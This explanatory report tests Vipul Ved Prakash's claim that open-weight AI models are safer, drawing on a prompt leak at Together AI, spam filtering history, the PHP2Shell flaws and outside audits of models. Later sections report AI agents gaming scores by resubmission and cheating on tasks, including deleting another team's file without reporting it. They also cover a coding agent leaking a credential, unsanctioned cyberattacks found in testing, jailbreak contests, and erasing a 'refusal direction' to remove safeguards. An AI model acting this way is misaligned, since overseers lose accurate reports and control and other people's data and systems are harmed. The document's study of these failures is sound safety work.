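# Vipul Ved Prakash on whether open-weight AI models are safer than closed ones

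## What Prakash has said about open models and risk

Vipul Ved Prakash is a software engineer and entrepreneur who runs Together AI, a San Francisco company that hosts AI models for other businesses. It specialises in models that anyone may download, unlike those that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Since 2023 Prakash has argued in company posts and interviews that AI should be open, so that people can inspect the models they use and a handful of corporations do not control the technology. Supporters of open models often use similar reasons to argue that these models are safer. Their opponents answer that criminals can download a published model too, and that nobody can take it back.

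Prakash first became known for fighting spam. He wrote Vipul's Razor, an open-source filter that pooled users' reports of junk mail, and in 2003 MIT Technology Review named him one of its 100 top young innovators for his anti-spam work, according to TechAviv's *Vipul Ved Prakash*. He co-founded the anti-spam company Cloudmark in 2001 and the social-media search company Topsy in 2007. Proofpoint later bought Cloudmark, and Apple bought Topsy in 2013, according to the Milken Institute's *Vipul Ved Prakash*. He then spent five years working on search at Apple. In 2022, he founded Together AI with several AI researchers, according to RAISE Summit's *Vipul Ved Prakash*.

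A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the developer to release the code and enough information about the data for someone else to study the model and rebuild it. A researcher with only the weights can probe what a model does but cannot check what its developer trained it on.

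Prakash does not keep to this distinction. In SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026), he describes a stampede towards "open-weights models" and, in the next sentence, the work that "open-source models" now do. He plainly means the same thing by both terms, so when he writes "open source", it is usually safer to read it as "open-weight".

### His statements from 2023 to 2026

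Prakash's fullest early statement dates from May 2023, when the company was less than a year old. In *Together’s $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform*, Prakash (2023) described a trend that he and his co-founders had seen when they first met. Training a large model took clusters of chips so expensive that a few corporations would end up with the models, while the open community behind earlier advances had little say in what came next. He wrote that open and decentralised alternatives were therefore going to be important, and "possibly critical for business and society". He added that open models would make developers and organisations better able to "understand, inspect, and utilize AI", with strong privacy protections and without tying them to one vendor.

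Most of what he has said since is already in that post. The post is cautious. He wrote "possibly" and named no particular harm that closed systems would cause or open ones would prevent.

Six months later, Together AI announced a larger funding round in *Our $102.5M Series A* (2023). The announcement opens with the company's belief that the future of AI is open source and a promise of a cloud platform on which developers everywhere can build. These opening lines do not mention risk.

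In early 2024 Prakash and his co-founder Ce Zhang, Together's chief technology officer, gave an interview to Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, titled *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*. Prakash described Together as being about "open and independent AI systems" and called AI one of the most consequential technologies of the time. He said the big laboratories had built platforms for their own models, and Together wanted to be the platform for everything else, including models that businesses build and own. He also said the top five models on the service were probably all open models that customers had fine-tuned, meaning they had trained a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour.

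Prakash (2024) returned to the theme of ownership that March in *Announcing $106M round led by Salesforce Ventures*, where he attributed the move to open-source models to the greater "transparency, control, and ownership" that organisations get over what they build. On the venture-capital podcast Grit, he estimated that the world is doing perhaps 0.1 percent of the AI it will do in ten years, which suggests how much he thinks depends on who controls it.

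*Lessons from Vipul Ved Prakash*, a web compilation, attributes to him a blunter warning about concentrated control of the best closed models, crediting Forbes India as the source. The page is poor evidence of anything he said because it mixes quotations and paraphrase under the same source labels. His signed 2023 post is a better guide to his view.

Prakash came closest to the idea of inspection in April 2026, when Together AI (2026) announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. He said in the press release that research advances most quickly if scientists can "actually see inside the models" they use, tailor them to their own fields and run them on a large scale. The benefit he names here is faster research. A physicist who opens up a model to make it work better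 on her own data is doing something quite different from a safety researcher who looks inside it for signs of deception, even if both need the same access.

In July 2026, Prakash spoke at the RAISE Summit in Paris with theCUBE, the video studio of the technology outlet SiliconANGLE. He gave two reasons why open-weight models matter. The first was cost. He said his customers see closed models costing between six and 60 times as much as open ones. The second was control, since customers can run an open model in a computing environment they choose, under their own security and compliance rules. He added that businesses worry about handing competitors a blueprint when they feed their internal processes into a closed model. His argument, as SiliconANGLE reported it, did not address catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control. The setting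 may partly explain this. Together AI was a leading sponsor of the summit, and its *The future of enterprise AI is open* summarized his message there as cost efficiency, data sovereignty and flexible infrastructure.

Others argued explicitly about openness and safety that summer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, covered an open letter on the importance of open-weight models, and on 31 July the AI developer Thinking Machines published its position in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company argued that safe open-weight models are public goods because they spread development and safety work widely and let outsiders inspect training choices. It added that open models carry real risks of misuse and that a release is irreversible. Prakash has made most of the points needed for the company's case in favour of open models, but he does not conclude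 in any of the statements above that open-weight models are safer than closed ones, nor does he discuss misuse.

### Inspection, control and confidentiality

His case contains three separate claims, and they support a conclusion about safety to very different degrees.

Prakash's claim about inspection is that people who hold a model's weights can examine it. They can run it as often as they like, watch its internal activity and test what happens when they change it. Inspection makes AI safer only if somebody competent does it and recognises the dangers they find, and the people who run the model act on the findings. Prakash doesn't address these conditions in his statements.

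The claim about control concerns who makes decisions about a model. If many firms can run and modify a capable model, its developer cannot withdraw it from them, raise the price at will or decide for everyone how it behaves. This does address the worry about a few corporations in the 2023 post. But the people who gain control include those who want to remove a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Spreading control can therefore lower one kind of risk while raising another, and the claim does not establish which effect is larger.

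Another claim is that openness protects a customer's data. This is about confidentiality and has little to do with whether a model is dangerous to anyone else. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building, but a stranger could still use the same weights to write malware.

Prakash nonetheless emphasized confidentiality most in 2026. "You are not sharing your data with a company that trains models," he told theCUBE. He added that customers have "complete control" over where their data resides and what happens with it, claims that events at his own company soon tested.

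### The leak of customer prompts

On 21 November 2026, Together AI notified customers in *Security event* of an incident involving some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. Prompts are the text that users send to a model, and they can include a company's source code. Customers had sent these prompts to Together AI's serverless inference service, which runs models on the company's own machines.

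Faisal (2026) describes the leak in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. Together AI had collected samples of requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, for software testing and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and tools. While the company was developing a separate, public code repository, an AI coding agent put a credential for the private repository in the public one. Automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed it, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples. The intruder searched them for passwords and keys to other services and tested the ones they found.

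Most of the sampled requests came from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. SiliconANGLE published Prakash's remark about complete control on 14 July.

Five of the keys that the intruder tested were bait. The security company Dragos had planted them in an experiment that its chief research officer described in November (Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*). His team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Each prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so any use of a key proved that someone had read the prompt containing it. The team found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which had known about it.

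Prakash apologised for the leak. Faisal reports that the company hired outside forensic investigators and is working with law enforcement. According to Faisal, it has no reason to believe that the intruder passed the data on, and it understands that the samples have since been deleted. The company also restricted its credentials, began checking all proposed code changes for secrets and revised its rules for coding agents. It made zero data retention the default for new accounts. Under this setting, a host does not routinely store prompts and answers. The change implies that new customers previously had to turn the setting on themselves. Moore wrote that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

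The problem is not limited to one company. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, reviewed its suppliers after the Dragos findings. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three of them and removed zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that hosts offer for particular models. The announcement linked to notices from Together AI and two other hosts, Novita and Phala. OpenRouter had still not named the three it dropped by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so a link to a host's notice does not prove that the host was dropped. Intruders also breached Fireworks, another AI infrastructure company, twice in October and took billing information, credentials and datasets, Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks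 says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

Novita's case is the most relevant to what Prakash told theCUBE. According to Faisal, the company confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to a service run by MiniMax, which trains models. If a customer chose an independent host to keep its data away from the model's developer, the data could have gone there anyway.

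None of this makes closed models more private. The published weights played no part in the Together AI leak, and a carelessly handled credential could expose a closed model's prompts the same way. But open weights don't make prompts confidential. On a shared service, the host sees the prompts, and the customer depends on the host's staff, software and habits, whoever made the model. Open weights do let the customer move the same model to another host or run it in-house. Running a large model in-house takes chips and engineers, though, and Together AI sells customers a way to avoid that. The data claim is therefore strongest for businesses that have least need of Prakash's company because they can run the models themselves.

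### The commercial interest

Prakash has a large financial stake in the success of open models. On 1 July 2026 Together AI announced that it had raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, and in the preceding quarter its annualised revenue had grown to $1.2 billion. These figures come from *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution*, a New York Times article carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, led the round, and one of its managing directors expects Together AI to go public. Prakash told theCUBE that in nine months the company had gone from serving 30 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) a month to more than 400 trillion, a roughly 13,000-fold increase.

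The company earns money when people run open models on its machines, and it depends on other developers, many of them Chinese, to keep releasing weights. A law against publishing the most capable models would leave it with fewer models to run. So Prakash has good reason to emphasize the benefits of openness and avoid discussing misuse, and his public statements fit that pattern.

Prakash's commercial interest in open models is only a reason to check what he says. It doesn't affect whether outsiders find dangerous flaws in models they can download. Companies that sell access to closed models have an interest too, because they gain if nobody may give a comparable product away, so disqualifying interested parties would exclude most of the industry on both sides. Prakash's attachment to open source also predates his company by some twenty years.

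Prakash's interest should affect how far readers take his word for things he asserts without evidence, such as a price gap of six to 60 times between open and closed models. Ashwin Sreenivas, a co-founder of the customer-service company Decagon, told the newspaper that tasks his firm had moved to Together AI cost between a fifth and a seventh of what they had cost on closed models. A JP Morgan report put the price per token of some Chinese models at one-fiftieth of that of American ones. These figures fit Prakash's range reasonably well, although the only one from a customer is at the bottom of it. His assurance about complete control of data held up less well.

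Prakash's company, Together, also keeps some of its software closed. Latent Space asked him how many of its techniques for running models quickly it would publish. He answered that much was already public, including FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up models, but that having the best inference software gave Together a competitive advantage and it was not rushing to release everything. He said the company discusses these decisions at length and may reverse them within months. A closed developer could defend keeping its weights private in much the same way. But a safety researcher loses far less when a company withholds software for running models, because that software mostly affects speed and price, while the weights largely determine what a model will do. Still, Prakash accepts in his own business that a commercial reason can be enough to keep something closed.

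## The comparison with open-source security software and spam filtering

The hosts of Latent Space asked Prakash how he had gone from secretive Apple to a company that wants everything open. He answered that he had a long background in open source and that Vipul's Razor was one of the first things he created. He added that Cloudmark built both an open side and a commercial product around open-source software. He did not argue, there or in his other statements described above, that Razor's history shows open AI models to be safer. Any link between Razor and AI safety is therefore a reconstruction of a case he could make.

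Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explicitly relied on the history of open-source software when he argued that open models are safer than closed ones, according to *Open-Access AI*, an article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) for the legal site Lawfare.

### How Vipul's Razor worked

Prakash released Razor in 1998. He reasoned that because a great many people receive the same spam message, the first few recipients could identify it and an automated system could spare everyone else. He described the mature design in Cloudmark's white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, of which he is evidently the main author.

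Razor users report spam through a program on their computer called an agent. The agent computes a signature, a short code derived from the message, and sends it to a server. According to LinuxLinks' *Vipul’s Razor*, the signature in the first version was a 20-character digest, which the server stored and passed on to other trusted servers. When another user receives mail, their agent computes a signature in the same way, looks it up in the shared catalogue, and filters out the message if it finds a match.

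According to the README for the second version of Vipul's Razor, bad reports occasionally led the first version to block legitimate bulk mail. The second version, which appeared in 2001, therefore required reporters to register and gave each a trust score. New reporters start at zero. They gain a little trust when established reporters confirm what they reported early, and lose more when the trusted majority disagrees with them. The system turns the reports into a confidence value between 0 and 100 for each signature, and users can choose how high the value must be before their agent blocks a message.

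Suppose a spammer sends an advertisement for fake pills to a million people. Assume for simplicity that each report adds the reporter's trust score to the confidence value and that a signature enters the catalogue at 50. Anita reports the message first, but she joined yesterday and has no trust yet, so the value stays at zero. Ben, whose score is 30, and then Carla, whose score is 25, also report it. The value reaches 55, the signature enters the catalogue, and the agents of everyone who hasn't received the message yet will block it. Anita may earn her first trust for reporting it early. If the message had been a newsletter that many people wanted, a reader with a score of 20 could have revoked it. The value would have fallen to 35, and the server would have dropped the signature. Such corrections took seconds, according to the white paper.

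Only part of this system was open. Anyone could download the agents and change their code under the Artistic License, the open-source licence listed on the project's SourceForge page. The catalogue and the trust scores sat on central servers. Cloudmark published a formula for the confidence value but noted that its live service used a variation that was harder to attack. The open agents also carried only two of the company's fingerprinting methods. (The white paper gives the total as six in one place and eight in another.)

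Cloudmark had reason to be careful, because spammers were learning how filters worked and disguising their mail to get past them, as Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues observed in *P2P-Based Collaborative Spam Detection and Filtering*. But one method described in Razor's README, the ephemeral signature, did not need to be kept secret. It covers only one section of a message, chosen by a random number that changes periodically. A spammer who knows exactly how this works may still not know which words to alter before the number changes again.

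### The case for publishing a security design

Razor's ephemeral signatures follow a rule that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its whole design, as long as the enemy lacks the key, a small secret that users can change. Razor's random number serves as its key. Designs leak sooner or later, so security that depends on keeping the design secret is unlikely to last.

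Applied to AI, Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing how a developer trained a model and how its safeguards work. It gives much less support to publishing the weights, because that leaves no secret key, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until its safeguards stop working. The principle gives little support to closed models either, because their secret is the weights, and a developer could not change stolen weights the way an army changes a key. The developer could train a new model, but the thief would still have the old one.

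The other argument for open security software is that more readers find more bugs. Anyone, from a bank to a hobbyist, can search public code for flaws without the vendor's permission and propose a fix. As with inspecting a model, the benefit depends on skilled readers and on somebody with time to act on what they find. A very widely used piece of open software tested both conditions in 2026.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

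PHP is an open-source programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. One flaw arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

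The flaws affected every version since 2012, so anyone could have found them for more than a decade. Auditors came close to finding them in 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on the first external review of PHP in years. The review covered only the most critical components because money was short, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, recalled in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he had reported two problems in the part of PHP that later caused the emergency. The auditors filed one of them as only a crash.

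A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw while fixing a problem Quarkslab had found. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or forcing many extension developers to change their code. Because the team decided by consensus and knew of no working attack, the repair stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure". People reading the code had at least found something wrong, but the team was slow to fix it.

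AI changed how much people reading the code could prove. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another line of attack on 24 August. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. Open code let several outside teams hunt for the same flaw, as supporters of openness would predict, but the AI that helped them was closed. The episode is therefore good evidence for publishing code but little evidence on whether developers should publish weights.

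The repair took ten weeks. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, Pearlman writes. A week before the release, Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors does the security work on PHP's core. Since July the group had confirmed and published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, responded to the emergency by calling for more money for open source in Quintin (2026), *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*.

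Details of the flaws leaked shortly before the official release of the fix. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, put out software containing it before the official release, so attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, before the leak, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

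Many servers will never get the fix. Analysts identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them used old versions that the project no longer repairs. According to Greig, the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might go unpatched. In *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, Alspach (2026) reported a threat analyst's view that small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget are the most exposed.

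Even so, the mass attack many people feared had not come by 26 October. A Dutch laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but researchers saw no widespread success, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later the security firm Dream revealed that an intruder had taken over 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) identifies the targets as firewalls running PHP 8.0.30. The October fixes covered only version 8.2 and later, so their owners depended on the manufacturer for a repair. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October repair, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches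 Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### How far the comparison holds for model weights

Open code helps security in several ways, and model weights share only some of them.

Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, and Kirov could point to the faulty part of PHP. Weights are billions of numbers, and no single line among them shows what the model will do, so someone who downloads a model is far from understanding it. The comparison still partly holds, because researchers can run experiments on published weights that a closed model's developer may not allow.

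Anyone who finds a faulty line in open-source code such as PHP can also rewrite it and offer the new version to the project. Nobel and colleagues argue that an outsider usually can't do this with an open-weight model, because the developer has kept the training data. They give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The overuse may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can only guess. They can fine-tune their own copy to drop the word, but they have to do it again when the developer releases a new model. For a deeper repair, they must ask the developer, much as a customer of a closed model would.

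The comparison is weakest once a flaw has a fix. PHP's developers could at least announce a fix to server owners who wanted it, since an unpatched server puts its owner at risk. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the flawed version, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy. Razor's central server, by contrast, could correct a bad catalogue entry within seconds, and every user's agent would use the correction at its next lookup.

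Razor resembles a closed model more than an open-weight one on both points. A developer that runs a closed model on its own machines can replace it overnight for all its users. A host such as Together AI can do the same for the customers of its shared service, but it cannot change copies that people have downloaded elsewhere. Central control also lets a developer make the model worse for every user at once.

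Of the ideas behind Razor, distrust of small groups carries over best to AI. Cloudmark argued in a white paper that the experts who ran blacklists of mail servers often relied on their own experience and strict policies, and so blocked legitimate mail on a wide scale. It said a large community of users was less prone to such bias. This is close to what Prakash later wrote about AI and a few corporations. But Razor also had a central system that weighed its users' votes and sent the result to everyone. People who download a model have no equivalent, so a user who finds a dangerous flaw in one can protect the others only by telling them.

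The Lawfare article itself contains part of the best reply to it. Nobel and colleagues grant that people all over the world can attack an open-weight model to find its weaknesses, and that the published findings can help developers of other models. A company with a closed model chooses its testers and often keeps their findings private. On this view, it matters less that nobody can repair last year's model, because developers can use what they learned from it in next year's. That seems right for flaws that show up as mistakes or bias, but it is much less reassuring if people can already use last year's model to do serious harm.

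Supporters of open models can also answer that missing training data is a reason to publish more, as Prakash's company, Together, has done. His co-founder Ce Zhang told Latent Space that Meta had described the data behind its first Llama model in detail without releasing it, so Together followed the recipe and published the result as a dataset called RedPajama. A second version contained 30 trillion tokens and about 40 ready-made quality measures, which let other developers filter the text in their own way. Such data would let outsiders trace a flaw to its source and, if they could afford the computing power, train a model without it. But Nobel and colleagues warn that making a model easier for outsiders to rebuild may also make it easier to misuse. Publishing the data also would not fix flawed copies that people already have.

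## How open weights help outside researchers check a model

Publishing a model's weights makes the model safer only if somebody inspects it, finds a flaw, works out a fix and gets the people who run the model to adopt it.

One fault a researcher might study is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user insists on something false. If a company releases a small model with this fault, the researcher needs its weights, a licence that permits experiments and enough computing power. She also has to find this model among many others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Skilled people can examine only a small share of them closely.

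To discover the fault, she needs a test that exposes it. Even a good test of the original model may reveal little about altered copies. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and warn that standard tests often miss such damage. She then needs a correction that stops the model from agreeing with users' false claims without making it reject their correct ones. Finally, everyone who runs the model has to replace their copy, and the developer of a published model cannot force them to.

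A flaw is repaired in the copies people use only if inspection, discovery, correction and adoption all succeed. If each succeeded four times in five, to use an invented rate, only about 41 percent of flaws would be repaired, which illustrates why a release alone guarantees little. Closed models go through the same stages, but the developer controls all of them and can complete adoption overnight. Open weights help most with inspection and discovery.

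### What each kind of access allows

In the influential paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Auditors of leading models had mostly had only this black-box access. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal activity. It lets an auditor calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. She can also look for the internal causes of a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to find out what it can do once its safeguards are gone. The paper also called for auditors to see the training data, the code and the developer's own test results.

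| Task | Through a closed model's service | With the weights | With the weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test behaviour | Yes, within the developer's terms and through its filters | Yes, with no outside filters | Yes, with no outside filters |
| Study internal activity | Only what the developer exposes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune | Only if the developer offers it | Yes | Yes, and retrain from scratch if money allows |
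| Repeat a result on a fixed version | Only while the developer keeps that version running | Yes, for as long as someone keeps a copy | Yes, for as long as someone keeps a copy |
| Trace a behaviour to its data | No | Only by inference | Yes, by searching the data and retraining without parts of it |

Open weights let researchers repeat each other's results, a benefit that gets less attention than it should. If a researcher reports that a closed model deceived her and the developer then replaces that model, other outside researchers can't check her claim. With published weights, a sceptic can run the same test on the same model years later.

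But weights alone do not give full transparency, because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, many releases described as open leave out the training data or code. With only the weights, a researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice can measure how often it does so and perhaps locate the internal activity involved, but she cannot tell whether the advice came from a few bad websites or from a later stage of training.

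Together AI's RedPajama datasets are an attempt to fill this gap. Ce Zhang told Latent Space that the company wanted people to learn together from the mistakes in its reconstruction of Llama's data. The chip company Cerebras improved that dataset by removing duplicates and released the result as SlimPajama. The second version of RedPajama has 30 trillion tokens, which developers are supposed to cut down to perhaps one or two trillion. Zhang said that someone could imitate the filter behind C4, an older Google dataset, in about 20 lines of code. Researchers can then compare models trained on differently filtered data to see which filtering choices cause a fault.

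RedPajama also shows how hard it is to inspect training data. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need roughly 170,000 years to get through version 2, so researchers have to search it with software and can only find what they think to look for. Because the first version is a reconstruction of Llama's training data, a poisoned document in it is only weak evidence about Llama. It would be much better evidence about a model trained on RedPajama itself.

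### AI agents that repaired small open models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows that open weights can let researchers correct a model's faults as well as inspect them. In the study, AI agents worked on ten measurable faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed Anthropic model, and two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic. But the agents repaired open models with 2 billion to 7 billion weights from other developers, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

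Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They were not allowed to use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

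Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100, because it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the gain on any one test is zero. An agent therefore could not score well by excelling on one test and neglecting the others.

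For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the faults were far from fixed. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and probably benefited from luck. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Still,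 an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If a shortage of skilled people limits the checking of open models, agents like these could make the supporters' argument considerably stronger than it was a few years ago.

These repairs depended on access to the weights. To protect against jailbreaks, the agents combined further training with edits to a model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that largely determines whether it refuses a request. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found this pattern in 2024 by studying open models. Their discovery also helps people remove a model's safeguards, since they can erase the pattern instead of strengthening it.

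The results are harder to interpret for frontier models, the most capable ones. Chen and colleagues ran the agents for a week on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and again reduced the ten faults. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That suggests the general approach can work near the frontier. It does not show that a particular repair discovered on a small model will work on a large one, because the agent made new training data for this experiment and could not propose new training methods. An outsider would also have needed Anthropic's help to run the experiment, since the early version was never public.

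Small models also can't show every fault that matters. Sycophancy may be visible in a single reply from a model with 2 billion weights, but some faults may appear only when a far more capable model works on a task for days. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also chose faults for which tests already existed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that where people find results hard to judge, automated safety research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Small open models are useful for developing and comparing methods, but a frontier model still needs to be examined directly.

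### Testing closed models from outside

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a closed model without its weights. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, with reports on 78 models. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

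Of 20 models tested, the seven that cheated least were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent), did worse. These results do not support the idea that open models already behave better. They also do not show that closing a model makes it behave well, because the rates for Google's closed models range from 8 to nearly 63 percent.

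Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In a contest that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8 percent of them. Many people can therefore test a closed model, but they see only its behaviour. Nobody can learn from such tests why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Other researchers also cannot repeat the tracker's tests exactly, because the company keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them.

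Under structured access, a developer lets chosen outsiders study a model in ways that ordinary customers cannot, but keeps the weights to itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A customer testing the model with its filters on could have missed this behaviour because the filters blocked the attacks. AISI published this unflattering result, so structured access does not always keep bad news from the public.

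### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR even deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

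METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. Studying published weights could not have produced this finding, because it concerns what happens inside the company.

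But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. This protection is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

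In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with access corrected the public picture, which counts strongly in favour of structured access, but the public also depended on such an outsider to learn how much less certain the company was in private.

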